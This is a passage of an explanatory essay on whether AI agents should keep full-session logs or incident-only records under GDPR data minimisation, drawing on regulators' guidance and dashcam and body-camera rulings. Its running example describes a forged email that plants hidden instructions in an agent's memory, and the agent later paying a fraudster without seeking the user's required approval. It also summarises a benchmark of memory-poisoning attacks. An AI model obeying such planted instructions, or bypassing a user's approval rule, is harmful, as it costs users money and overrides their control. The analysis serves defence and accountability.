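# Incident-only records for AI agents: what data minimisation allows, requires and leaves out

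## What is the difference between an incident record and a full-session log?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. As it works, it reads messages, writes out reasoning and calls other programs. The people who run it can keep a full log of every session, or they can have the device save an incident record only when something goes wrong and discard the rest. The European principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a stated purpose needs, seems to favour incident records, but people who investigate accidents or argue about them in court often need the full log.

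*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an agent that arranges a business trip. The agent finds the trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, looks up exchange rates and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee a plan. It works in a loop, and each pass through the loop is a step. In each step, the harness, which is the program around the language model, gives the model a text containing its instructions, the user's request and the results so far. The model outputs the next action, such as searching the inbox. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again.

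A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do, points out that a large task may take several sessions. The AEPD guide notes that language models have no memory of their own, so an agent needs a separate store, such as a file or a database, to remember anything between sessions.

### A payment to the wrong account

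Suppose a personal agent on a laptop has access to its user's email and bank account. On Monday she asks it to sort her inbox. One message is from a fraudster posing as the builder who is mending her roof. It gives a new account number for the firm and contains hidden instructions for any AI assistant to remember that number. The agent stores the false account number in its memory and finishes the session, and nothing on the screen looks odd.

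On Thursday the user gives the agent an afternoon of household paperwork. The session lasts three hours and takes 1,200 steps, and near the end the agent pays the builder's invoice into the fraudster's account. The user has a standing rule that the agent must ask before it pays anyone new, but the agent doesn't ask because the payee is already in its memory. The laptop also has a trigger, which is a rule or classifier that decides when to save an incident record. This one compares each payment with the bank's history, and it fires when the agent pays the invoice but does not stop the payment.

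The case is invented, but its Monday half has been close to routine in the laboratory. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built a simulated email assistant with long-term memory and used a single crafted email to plant instructions in that memory. The instructions lay dormant until the user brought up a sensitive subject such as tax or health, when the assistant emailed the user's message to the attacker. With no defence on the memory, and 100 harmless sessions between the planting and the trigger, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini and up to 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Defences cut the rate to between 0 and 5% in most set-ups, but sometimes reduced the assistant's usefulness too much to be practical.

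Those attacks stole information. To divert money, an attacker would need an agent with access to a bank account, and some people already give their agents that access. Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, reported the bank's warning about giving passwords to AI agents.

### What each record contains

A full-session log is a record of every input, reasoning step, tool call and output in a session. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a log that contains a session identifier, the name and version of the harness, the models involved where known, and a timeline of events. Each event has an identifier, a type and a time. The events include the prompt, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), each tool call with its arguments, the result of the call, and the agent's reply. Many people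 have files like this without having asked for them. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes its session logs to a folder on the user's machine.

Designers disagree about how much a full-session log should contain. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing tool that also captures the complete text assembled before each call to the model, every change to a file in the agent's workspace, and each time the harness selected, inserted or altered a memory. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) deliberately leaves out the reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. A bare list of times and actions falls well short of a full log by any account. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, counts an operation's context as logged only if the log includes the operation's inputs and outputs.

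That content also makes the log a liability. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's agent logs, covering 45 sessions, and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 sessions. These strings appeared in 1,326 records. The developer had typed only 44 of those; in the rest, the agents had repeated the secrets in their own messages or passed them into commands. The whole collection took up 76 megabytes, so saving disk space is a poor reason to delete such logs. A personal agent's log would presumably contain fewer access keys and much more of other people's correspondence.

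An incident record is the limited set of data that the device saves when it detects a violation or an incident. Its core can be very small. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a minimal event record with an identifier, the event type, who or what acted, the policy that applied and its version, the time, a reference to the previous record, a signature, and a hash (a short fingerprint that anyone can use to check a file but not to read it). *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a richer sample entry for a single tool call, which links the call to the session, the agent's plan at that moment and the permission the agent used, and labels where the data came from and where they went next.

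Most designs for an incident-only recorder would add a pre-event window, the activity just before the trigger. If the laptop's window is 20 steps, it would cover about three minutes of Thursday's three hours.

| | Thursday's full-session log | Incident record from the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Session, software versions, a time for each of the 1,200 steps | Session, software versions, times for the last 20 steps |
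| The user's instructions | Everything she typed that afternoon | Only what she typed in the last three minutes |
| Material the agent read | Every email, page and document it opened, most of it unrelated to the payment | Whatever it opened in the window, probably the builder's invoice |
| Memory | Every entry it retrieved, including the false payee | The false payee, if the agent retrieved it within the window |
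| Reasoning | All of it | The last 20 steps |
| The payment | Amount, payee, account number, the bank's response | The same, with the rule that fired |
| Monday's email | Absent | Absent |

An incident record also differs from an incident report, which someone later sends to an authority or publishes. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, stress the difference between the evidence to log and the information to disclose. They gathered the views of 23 experts on attacks against agents and found no reporting standard for such cases. Their own list of useful elements amounts to a full-session log and more, since it includes all messages, all reasoning, all data read and written, every tool call, and the chain of people or agents who passed the task along.

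### Violations, misuse and incidents

A recorder that saves "only when something goes wrong" needs a definition of wrong, and three different things compete for the word.

A violation is an act that breaks a rule set for the agent or its user, whether or not harm follows or the user is at fault. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) deals with cases where employees ask in good faith for ordinary work and the agent breaks company policy while following their instructions. For example, an agent might read a confidential document early in a session and later include some of it in a message to an outsider. Nobody intended the disclosure, and the agent could not see the fact that made it forbidden.

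Misuse is a violation that starts with the user, for example by asking the agent to write fraudulent emails aimed at a particular victim. The incident record, stored on the user's laptop, is then evidence against the user, who therefore has a motive to delete it.

An incident is an event in which an agent's use causes harm or nearly does. The OECD, whose definitions much of this field borrows, requires actual harm. Its definition of an AI incident, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), covers harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The broader definition is useful because investigators can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident.

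Harm can also occur without a violation. Ezell and colleagues mention a user who gave an agent remote access to a computer, which the agent then made unusable by changing it. Whether the agent broke a rule depends on whether anyone had written a rule against such changes. In the wrong-payment case, the agent broke a rule and the user lost her money without misusing anything, so the event is both a violation and an incident. Monday's event is less clear, because saving a tradesman's bank details is an ordinary thing for an assistant to do and nobody had lost anything yet.

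### Who has an interest in the record

The user has the most to gain and lose from a full-session log. It records her correspondence, purchases and worries, but it is also her best evidence if the bank asks why she sent money to a stranger. The log also affects the interests of people who write to her, though nobody asked them. When the agent opens her inbox, her sister's medical news and a neighbour's complaint go into the log. The AEPD guide warns that logs can collect data on third parties who have nothing to do with the purpose at hand. It treats the log both as a safeguard, because someone can use it to audit the agent, and as a possible instrument of "hyper-surveillance".

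The deploying organisation, which offers the agent or puts it to work, usually chooses what to log. That choice affects whether it is the controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. With agents, it is often hard to determine who the controller is. The *Tech futures* report on agentic AI from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, lists responsibility along the supply chain first among the new risks.

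The model provider may be a different company, and if the model runs on its servers, the text of every call passes through them. An incident-only recorder on the laptop therefore does not determine what records exist elsewhere. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. The longer period is itself a kind of incident-based retention. Payment services also hold records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases by agents, creates records that can show what information each participant received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Such records may help in a dispute over the transfer, but they would not show how the false payee got into the agent's memory.

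A data protection authority may object to a large store of private messages, and an authority that handles accidents may object if there isn't one. The last party to consider is the injured person. In this case that is the user, but it could as easily be the builder, who has mended a roof, hasn't been paid and has no access to the laptop.

### Monday's email

The last row of the table shows a gap in the full-session log. Thursday's log would show the agent fetching an account number from memory and paying into it, but not the email, because the agent read the email in a different session. In a milder example from Ezell and colleagues, the log of an agent working in a browser may not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

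If the memory entry records its source, an investigator can trace it back to Monday. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording such provenance, along with every memory read and write. Without it, the investigator may be unable to trace the entry, and Das and colleagues found that in some memory designs a planted entry leaves nothing that the user can inspect. If somebody had kept a full-session log on Monday, it would contain the email, but the investigator would still have to think to look there. An incident-only recorder would have kept nothing from Monday, because nothing triggered it that day.

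A longer pre-event window would not obviously solve this. To reach back from Thursday's payment to the email, the window would have to cover three days and every session in between, which would effectively make it a full log. Pustozerova and colleagues list how much activity to log before and after an incident among the open research questions.

Data minimisation calls for deciding what a purpose needs before collecting any data. When the purpose is to explain accidents, what is needed becomes clear only after an accident. On Monday evening, the poisoned email was one of perhaps sixty messages the agent had read, and no one could have known that it would matter. A rule to keep only what is needed would have excluded it, but keeping everything that might turn out to be needed would have meant storing all sixty messages, with their senders' private information, and doing the same for every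 user whose agent never paid the wrong person.

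## What does data minimisation require of someone who keeps agent logs?

The data-minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose they are processed for. It doesn't set a retention period or list permitted fields, so people who keep agent logs have to work out what it allows based on what the logs are for.

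Data minimisation is older than the GDPR. In 1980 the OECD issued privacy guidelines that called for limits on collecting personal data but didn't specify those limits. They also expected collectors to state a purpose by the time of collection and to hold only data relevant to it. The EU's 1995 directive went further and barred data that were excessive for the purpose. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner from 1997 to 2014, developed an engineering version that she called privacy by design. She argued that developers should build the limits into a system and make the most private setting the default, so that people who change nothing are still protected. Article 5 of the GDPR tightened the directive's "not excessive" to "limited to what is necessary", and Article 25 made Cavoukian's approach to design and default settings a legal duty.

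The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, advises in *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) that a controller who buys off-the-shelf software should switch off any function that has no legal basis or doesn't fit the intended purpose. A company that installs a coding agent such as Claude Code and leaves its default session logging on has in effect decided to keep full logs, and it needs a reason for keeping them.

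### Who has to follow the rule

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so the woman whose agent paid the fraudster can keep whatever logs she likes on her own laptop. The AEPD's guidance also excludes domestic use. The company that made her agent is a controller if it receives the records and decides what to use them for. If nothing leaves the laptop, the company may hold no personal data, and the EDPB notes that Article 25 does not directly address software producers. So an incident-only recorder in a private home may be largely exempt from data minimisation, the rule people cite in its favour.

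The situation is different in an office. Suppose the same agent works for a bookkeeper at a company that manages rented flats, and Monday's forged email leads to the same wrong payment. The inbox also holds tenants' letters about arrears, illnesses and noisy neighbours. Because the company decides what to log and why, it is the controller and owes duties to the tenants, the builder and the bookkeeper.

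### The test, step by step

The company has to decide the log's purpose before it designs the log. Ireland's Data Protection Commission sets the deadline at the moment of collection in its *Principles of Data Protection*. The purpose also needs one of the legal bases in Article 6, such as consent, a contract, a legal obligation or the controller's legitimate interests. Security logs usually rely on legitimate interests, which the AEPD accepts for cybersecurity processing that is necessary and proportionate. Minimisation applies whatever the basis, as PPC Land's *CJEU limits Meta's data use for ads* reported of a 2024 ruling, so the bookkeeper's consent would not make an excessive log lawful.

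Next the company has to show that each category of data serves the purpose. The EDPB gives the example of a bookshop that requires a date of birth, a phone number and a home address on its order form. A customer who pays in advance needn't give the first two, and someone buying an e-book needn't give an address either.

Relevant data can still fail the data minimisation test if a less intrusive method would work. The EDPB wants controllers to ask first whether they need personal data at all, and then whether fewer or less detailed data would do. In its example, a transport company studies passengers' routes to improve its timetable. A ticket number could identify a traveller in a thinly populated area, so the company does not keep the number after the trip. Where a risk of identification remains, it also removes the beginning and end of the route.

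The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a strict view of necessity in the Mousse case, which it summarised in *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). The French rail company SNCF Connect required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" before buying a ticket. Mousse, an LGBT association, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021, according to SCL, a British association for technology law. The court held that the customer's title was not "objectively indispensable" to the purchase, in particular where the aim was to personalise commercial messages. A railway can write a polite email without knowing the customer's gender. Similarly, convenience alone doesn't justify including a field in an agent log.

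The EDPB expects a controller to base the retention period on the purpose of the processing, to be able to justify it, and preferably to automate deletion. This applies to logs and backups too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company needs to compare old and new extracts from medical records, so it keeps some of them for three months, encrypted and on a server that only one department can access.

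Finally, the company has to write all this down, because the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance. For an agent log, that would mean recording a reason and a deletion date for each category of data, and checking periodically that the reasons still hold. The EDPB allows controllers to consider cost when they choose their methods, but not to use it as an excuse for breaching the data protection principles.

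### Four purposes for one log

The company might want agent records to detect violations, report them, explain accidents or defend itself against claims. The EDPB warns that needing data for a purpose does not justify every kind of processing, so the company has to apply the necessity test separately to each use.

Software has to examine nearly everything to detect a violation, but it needs to keep almost none of it. Once it has checked a payment, it can delete the inputs. The check still counts as processing and needs a legal basis, as does a pre-event window, even one that holds only the last 20 steps. The EDPB also tells controllers to watch their "temporary" copies. But an automatic check that discards what it reads is less intrusive than a log that a manager can browse. Measuring how often the check misses a bad payment is a further purpose, and a small sample of sessions would probably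 be enough for it.

A report needs even less data. The recipient will want the type of event, the time, the software version, the rule and the size of the loss. The tenants' letters add nothing, and a pseudonym can usually replace the bookkeeper's name. For reporting, an incident record easily passes the test that a full-session log fails.

Necessity is hardest to judge when the purpose is explaining accidents, because nobody can tell in advance which email will matter. "Necessary" can't mean that somebody will eventually use a particular email. Under that test the company could keep no emails, and no backup would pass either, yet the EDPB expects controllers to keep backups and logs as far as information security requires. Under the British regulator's general guidance on minimisation, an employer may record the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work, even though it hopes never to need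 them, but recording everybody's would be excessive. The test is whether the accident is foreseeable and whether this kind of data would help if it happened.

By that reasoning, the company has a decent case for keeping detailed logs of sessions in which the agent can make payments or change its own memory, but a poor one for sessions in which it only summarises letters. It should also look for a method that stores less data, such as recording the source of each memory entry instead of copying every message the agent reads. This works only as long as the bookkeeper keeps the original message. An unpaid builder will probably complain within a month or two, so the company could keep the logs for that long, plus some margin.

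Under the GDPR, a person's right to have data erased gives way where someone needs the data for a legal claim. Before any dispute exists, though, almost anything could be relevant to some imaginable lawsuit. Foreseeable claims are narrower. The builder might sue for his money, or the bank might refuse a refund and say the company was careless. Those are reasons to keep payment records, instructions and approvals, perhaps until the time limit for suing has passed, but not a tenant's letter about her neighbour's dog. Once a real dispute arises, the company may have a duty to preserve records.

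### Choosing a purpose that needs everything

Data minimisation limits a log to what its purpose requires, and the controller chooses that purpose. A company that wants a full log can declare that it needs to reconstruct any agent session completely. Every input and reasoning step then becomes necessary by definition, and minimisation seems to exclude nothing.

A company that does this may be acting in good faith. Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University, argues in an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that companies need a durable, searchable trace of every run to meet their duties under the GDPR. He describes an agent that, while scheduling a meeting with a doctor, reads a discharge note mentioning diabetes and labels the mailbox "endocrinology". Without a trace, the company couldn't tell people what the agent had done with their data. The trace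 he proposes would hold the plan, the tool calls, the *categories* of data involved and where the data went, which is much less than a copy of everything the agent read.

The first of several rules that limit the manoeuvre is that a purpose has to be specific. The EDPB wants it to explain why the controller is processing the data, and "full reconstruction" describes an amount of data more than a reason. In a 2013 opinion, the board's predecessor gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a phrase that is usually too vague without further detail. "To find out how a payment went to the wrong account" would be a better purpose, and it raises the question of why the controller needs the tenants' letters. The rule is a weak limit, though, because a competent lawyer can write a specific purpose for every category of data in the log.

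Proportionality is harder to avoid through careful drafting, as Schrems v Meta shows. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had posted nothing sensitive on his Facebook page. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, Meta followed his browsing through plug-ins on other websites, and he received adverts that related to his sexuality. In advertising, as in accident investigation, each extra fact has some value, so there is no natural point at which to stop collecting. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU accepted that personalised advertising was a purpose but refused to conclude that everything useful for it was necessary. It held that minimisation rules out using all the data "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data", in the wording of SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by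 Max Schrems*. The court drew on its 2022 ruling about a Latvian tax office that wanted data on people advertising cars online, in which it had said that a controller must not collect data in a general and indiscriminate way.

The court's ruling rules out logs that cover everything and are kept forever, but it doesn't settle much about more limited ones. A company that keeps full logs of payment sessions for 60 days, with the tenants' letters removed, has restricted both how long it keeps data and what type it keeps. The court gave no figure for judging whether those restrictions are enough.

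Where the legal basis is legitimate interests, the company must also weigh its interest against those of the people in the log. The AEPD distinguishes the risk of a leak, which may never happen, from the recording of all a person's communications, which is certain to affect that person's rights as soon as it happens. Encryption makes a leak less likely, but the communications are still recorded, so the company has to justify the recording itself or record less.

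Together, these limits would probably stop a company from logging every session of every agent indefinitely in case an investigator asks. The company could probably still keep full logs of risky sessions for some months if it could point to real frauds of the kind it feared. The limits don't require it to adopt an incident-only recorder. The outcome is hard to predict because the controller makes the first assessment and regulators can misjudge it too. For example, the CNIL saw no breach in the railway's form, but about four years later the CJEU disagreed about whether the title was necessary.

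### Keeping too little

The principle begins with the word "adequate", which people who quote it in favour of deletion often overlook. Adequacy can require recording more data. The EDPB describes a health institution where two patients arrive at the same time for the same treatment. If staff record only names, they may confuse the two, so the institution needs a further identifier for each.

Similarly, suppose the incident record shows only that an agent under the bookkeeper's login paid a new payee without asking, against company rules. That is adequate for statistics, but not for her manager to decide whether she was careless. Every field is accurate, but the record gives a wrong picture of her because it omits the fact that would clear her, which is that the false account number came from a forged email and was already in the agent's memory.

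Data must be adequate for the purpose the controller chose, but Article 5(1)(c) doesn't require the controller to choose explaining accidents as a purpose. A company that keeps only a count of violations, and uses it only as a count, doesn't breach the article. Any duty to be able to explain what an agent did has to come from elsewhere, such as the GDPR's rules on security and accountability or the logging duties in the EU's AI Act.

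### The Spanish guidance on agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guide addresses agent logs more directly than the general guidelines do, and its advice appears at first to conflict with itself.

For traceability, the agency wants logs of "the information processed by all reasoning processes", covering inputs and outputs, along with the sources and services the agent used. It also suggests keeping the data that led to a decision, the intermediate traffic between steps and the settings that control the model's randomness, so that the decision can be repeated. It wants these logs for privacy reasons, because they let a controller answer people who ask what happened to their data, check whether an agent used health data it didn't need, and catch employees who abuse the agent.

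The same agency wants logs to hold "the essential information for an adequate level of traceability and security". It recommends pseudonyms and expiry dates. It also advises a selective "no log" policy for components that serve several purposes, such as a language model shared by different departments.

The AEPD's "no log" policy covers the shared component, which would record only where a request came from and what type it was. Each activity can still keep the content in its own log. In the property company, the bookkeeping agent and the tenants' helpdesk might call the same model. If the model's server stored every prompt, it would build up a combined file on tenants' rents and complaints that neither department needs. The policy prevents this second copy and the profiling it would make possible, but it doesn't reduce what the bookkeeping log holds.

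The advice to log only the "essential" is harder to interpret. If traceability means recording the inputs and outputs of all reasoning, then everything is essential and the advice excludes nothing. The AEPD's definition allows a narrower reading, in which traceability means knowing the life cycle of data: where they came from, when, who changed them and where they went. A log can show that step 412 took an account number from a certain message and wrote it to memory, without containing the message. This reading is hard to reconcile with the recommendation on repeatability, because nobody can rerun a decision unless the messages still exist in the form in which the agent read them.

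Pseudonyms raise a similar problem. Replacing the bookkeeper's name with a code is simple, and the AEPD's advice is mainly about users. Replacing the names inside emails is harder and can spoil the evidence, because the forged message worked by using the real builder's name. Software would have to replace each name consistently throughout the log and store the key securely. No drafting can resolve the conflict between expiry dates and late discovery, since a log may be deleted before anyone discovers the incident.

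The guide is coherent because the AEPD offers its measures as a list to choose from. It tells controllers to pick those that demonstrably serve their purpose and warns against adding safeguards for show. On this reading, detailed traces are for high-stakes processing and essential-only logs are for the rest. This is sensible, but it still leaves the controller to decide what is essential, which was the original problem.

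The guide's most useful advice may be to limit what the agent reads. An agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. If it asks the organiser, no log can contain the other guests' details. If the property company gave its bookkeeping agent a folder of invoices and supplier emails instead of the whole inbox, a full-session log would still include Monday's forgery but not the tenants' letters.

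### The French note

France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) published a note with the CNIL in July 2026, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes the note as exploratory and non-binding, so it is evidence only of how officials are thinking.

They take a similar view to the AEPD. They would like agents to be traceable enough that someone could reconstruct the whole decision process. For every task, the user should be able to see which personal data, agents and outside services were involved, and in what order. But they also note that an agent may process only the data strictly necessary for its task. They suggest giving each agent a separate memory with a size limit and entries that expire.

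The note explains why this is difficult more openly than the Spanish guide does. Legislators wrote the GDPR when people decided how data would be processed, for purposes they had set in advance, whereas an agent chooses some of its operations as it works. CIANum calls the problem unresolved and proposes that the EDPB write recommendations specifically for agents. The EDPB and the European Commission were already drafting guidelines, due by the end of 2026, on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact.

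### Illnesses and offences

Two further articles of the GDPR affect the choice between full logs and incident records, and they push in opposite directions.

Article 9 prohibits the processing of data about health, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, sexual orientation and some other matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. A tenant who asks for a repair because damp is aggravating her asthma has put health data in the inbox, and a full-session log copies them. In a 2023 ruling, also about Meta, the CJEU held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. The exception for data needed in legal claims fits the record of an actual loss far better than months of routine sessions. For a company that relies on legitimate interests, Article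 9 may be a more serious obstacle to full logs than minimisation is.

Article 10 is the difficult one for incident records. It permits the processing of personal data relating to criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. Suppose the bookkeeper had told the agent to write fraudulent emails to tenants and the trigger had fired. The device would save a short file connecting a named person with an apparent crime. A full log might contain the same act among thousands of harmless ones, but an incident-only recorder picks out the wrongdoing and labels it. If the company gathers such files from all its staff, the collection begins to resemble a private register of offences.

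It is unclear whether Article 10 applies to such a file. Most violations are not offences. For example, an agent that ignores a spending limit breaks a company rule but not a criminal law. The CJEU has given "offences" a broad European meaning that includes Latvian penalty points for bad driving, and it has held that data about a prosecution count even if the court never establishes guilt. Neither ruling concerned a suspicion raised by software on a private company's laptop. British law expressly includes alleged offences, and it allows processing to detect unlawful acts under certain conditions. Elsewhere, the answer depends on national statutes. A cautious company would have the device record the act and the rule without a legal label, but this is only a partial safeguard because a file of fraudulent emails relates to fraud even if it isn't labelled that way.

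### California and Maryland

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 5, and the states differ on who sets the purpose. California's privacy statute requires a business to collect and keep personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. A business can therefore justify collecting and keeping more by disclosing more purposes, although the state's regulations limit this to what consumers would reasonably expect.

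Under Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, data must be necessary for the specific product or service the consumer requested, and sensitive data must be strictly necessary. A company in Maryland therefore can't justify a larger log by saying it wants to reconstruct everything, since no customer requested that. The Act doesn't protect people as employees, so it wouldn't cover the bookkeeper, but California's law would if her employer were large enough. Both laws have exceptions for legal claims, and a business with a full log would presumably rely on them.

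## How have courts and regulators judged cameras that save only incidents?

Dashcams and body cameras already work much as an incident-only recorder for an agent would. The camera films continuously into a small memory, overwrites the oldest footage and keeps a clip only after a jolt, a button press or a signal from detection software. Since 2018, courts and regulators in Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands have examined several such devices under data protection law. Much of the argument was about footage from before the trigger, which corresponds to the pre-event window in an agent's records.

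### A collision in Magdeburg

In September 2014 two cars turned left side by side at a junction in the German city of Magdeburg and collided. Each driver accused the other of leaving his lane. A passenger couldn't say exactly where the cars had been, and an expert found both stories technically possible. One driver had a dashcam, but the local court refused to watch the video and awarded him half of his €2,740 in damages. The regional court rejected his appeal.

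The case reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, which agreed with the lower courts in *Urteil VI ZR 233/17* (2018) that the recording was unlawful. The camera regularly filmed for about four hours at a time for no particular reason, and the driver's 40-second clip came from one of these long recordings. The statute then in force allowed such filming only if it was necessary, which the court took to mean that no reasonable alternative was less intrusive. Continuous recording failed this test because a camera can instead save a short clip when a sensor registers a collision or hard braking. Most of the continuous footage would have been useless for reconstructing an accident, but it showed when other people had been on those streets, how they travelled and sometimes who was with them.

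The Bundesgerichtshof held that the balance of interests could favour a dashcam's owner only if the camera had protections such as triggered recording, blurring people, or automatic deletion that the owner can't prevent. The regional court had already objected that the driver alone decided whether anything worth keeping had happened. The Bundesgerichtshof didn't decide which protections would be enough, because the camera in this case had none, so its ruling doesn't approve all triggered dashcams.

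Yet the court also held that the lower courts should have watched the video. German civil procedure has no general ban on unlawfully obtained evidence, so the court weighed both sides' interests. The other driver had chosen to drive on a public road, where anyone could watch him. Accidents happen so fast that witnesses are rarely reliable, and experts often lack firm facts to work from. The video might equally have helped the other driver. German law already requires people involved in an accident to stay and identify themselves, so a short clip added little to that burden. The court left the protection of pedestrians and cyclists in the rest of the footage to data protection law, under which regulators can impose fines. It accepted that its decision might encourage people to use dashcams but didn't think civil trials should be used to prevent this.

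The judgment came ten days before the GDPR took effect. In January 2019 Germany's data protection authorities applied similar reasoning to the new regulation in their *Positionspapier zur Unzulässigkeit von Videoüberwachung aus Fahrzeugen* (2019). They wrote that the law hardly permits dashcams, and that an exception is conceivable only for a camera designed to ensure short recordings with a specific cause. Even then the driver must inform the people filmed, which the authorities conceded is difficult from a moving car. They also warned that a fine could cancel out what a driver gained by using the video in court. The dispute in Magdeburg was over about €1,370. A company that keeps unlawful full logs of its agents could likewise be fined for collecting evidence that a German court may still consider.

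### Ticket inspectors in Stockholm

Storstockholms Lokaltrafik (SL), which runs Stockholm's public transport, began giving its ticket inspectors body cameras in December 2018. Each camera recorded pictures and sound throughout the shift and erased everything older than two minutes, which SL later cut to one minute. When an inspector pressed a button, the camera kept the last minute and carried on recording. SL told inspectors to press it whenever they issued a penalty fare or faced a threat.

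SL gave three purposes: preventing threats, documenting them, and making sure that it billed the right person. It argued that these were a single operation, because threats nearly always arise when an inspector issues a penalty fare, and inspectors couldn't realistically handle the camera differently each time. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, disagreed in its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2021), assessing safety and identification separately and reaching a different conclusion on each.

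IMY accepted that inspectors needed cameras for safety. They had reported 110 incidents in 2019 and 226 in the first eleven months of 2020, many of them verbal, so sound was useful as well as pictures. Recording was lawful once an inspector pressed the button during a threat. The loop was harder to justify because it captured everyone who passed an inspector, including children, and many of these people depended on the network. IMY agreed that footage from just before an incident can be necessary, but it found a minute far too long and said it could have accepted at most 15 seconds. Its reasoning on necessity includes no calculation to support that limit.

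IMY entirely rejected the combination of video, sound and loop recording for identifying passengers. It reasoned that an inspector needs little further proof if a passenger shows an identity card, and that otherwise a still photograph or something similar would be enough. SL issued about 30,000 penalty fares a year and had dropped only 38 cases over identity theft between January and November 2020, though the pandemic had reduced inspections. According to SL, about 90% of passengers showed identification to inspectors with cameras, compared with about 60% without, but this didn't change IMY's conclusion.

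IMY also found that SL had told passengers too little, even though the camera usually erased the footage within a minute. The inspectors' badges, seven centimetres across, weren't enough because many passengers would notice them only once the camera was already filming. IMY fined SL 16 million kronor (about €1.4 million), of which 4 million was for the loop, 8 million for the identification footage and 4 million for failing to inform passengers properly.

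### What became of the fine

The 15-second limit did not last, so it shouldn't be cited as a rule of European law. SL appealed, and in January 2023 the administrative court of appeal in Stockholm found no proven breach in the use of the loop against threats and violence. It did find a breach in the use of the cameras for identification and set the fine at 8 million kronor, according to the court's annual review (Kammarrätten, 2024). Finding no proven breach is weaker than approving a one-minute loop, but IMY didn't pursue the point. In its *Komplettering av överklagande i mål nr 870-23* (2023), it asked the Supreme Administrative Court to reconsider only the 4 million kronor for poor information.

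The remaining dispute was over which of two GDPR articles applied. Article 13 covers data collected from the person concerned, whom the controller must inform at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere and gives the controller up to a month to inform people, with an exemption where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The Supreme Administrative Court explained in *Begäran om förhandsavgörande enligt artikel 267 FEUF*, its referral to the CJEU, that the appeal court had annulled this part of the fine because it thought Article 13 requires some conscious act by the person, which a passenger does not perform by merely walking past a camera.

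The CJEU disagreed on 18 December 2025. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) reports the court's holding that which article applies depends on the source of the data, and that a body camera collects data directly from the people it films, even if they are passive. Otherwise, companies could film people first and tell them later, which would make hidden surveillance easier. The controller can provide the information in layers, with a warning sign first and the details somewhere accessible. When Pingen wrote in January 2026, the Swedish court had yet to rule on the last 4 million kronor.

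### Teslas that filmed the street

Tesla's Sentry Mode uses four exterior cameras to guard a parked car against theft and vandalism. The Dutch data protection authority investigated it and published a statement in February 2023, reprinted in PONT Data&Privacy's *Tesla makes camera settings more privacy-friendly after AP investigates* (2023). By default, the cameras had filmed everything around the car continuously while Sentry Mode was on and kept an hour of footage each time. Katja Mur, a board member of the authority, said that if every car did this, "no one could go anywhere in public without being watched", as Gizmodo reported.

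Tesla changed the software after the investigation began. The cameras are now off by default and store at most ten minutes of footage when the owner turns them on, according to DataEthics' *Tesla Makes Camera Settings More Privacy-Friendly*. The headlights flash to warn passers-by. The authority imposed no fine. Tesla chose the ten-minute limit, which is not a legal requirement.

According to IAPP's *Netherlands' DPA investigation prompts changes to Tesla security cameras*, the authority also concluded that car owners, not Tesla, are legally responsible for the images. The exemption for household activities doesn't cover these owners, because the CJEU held in 2014 that it doesn't apply to a camera that covers even part of a public space. Owners were therefore answerable for an hour of footage recorded under Tesla's default setting, and Tesla solved the problem with an update. Makers of personal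 agents are in a similar position, because their default settings largely determine what their customers' laptops record.

### A camera pointed at the driver

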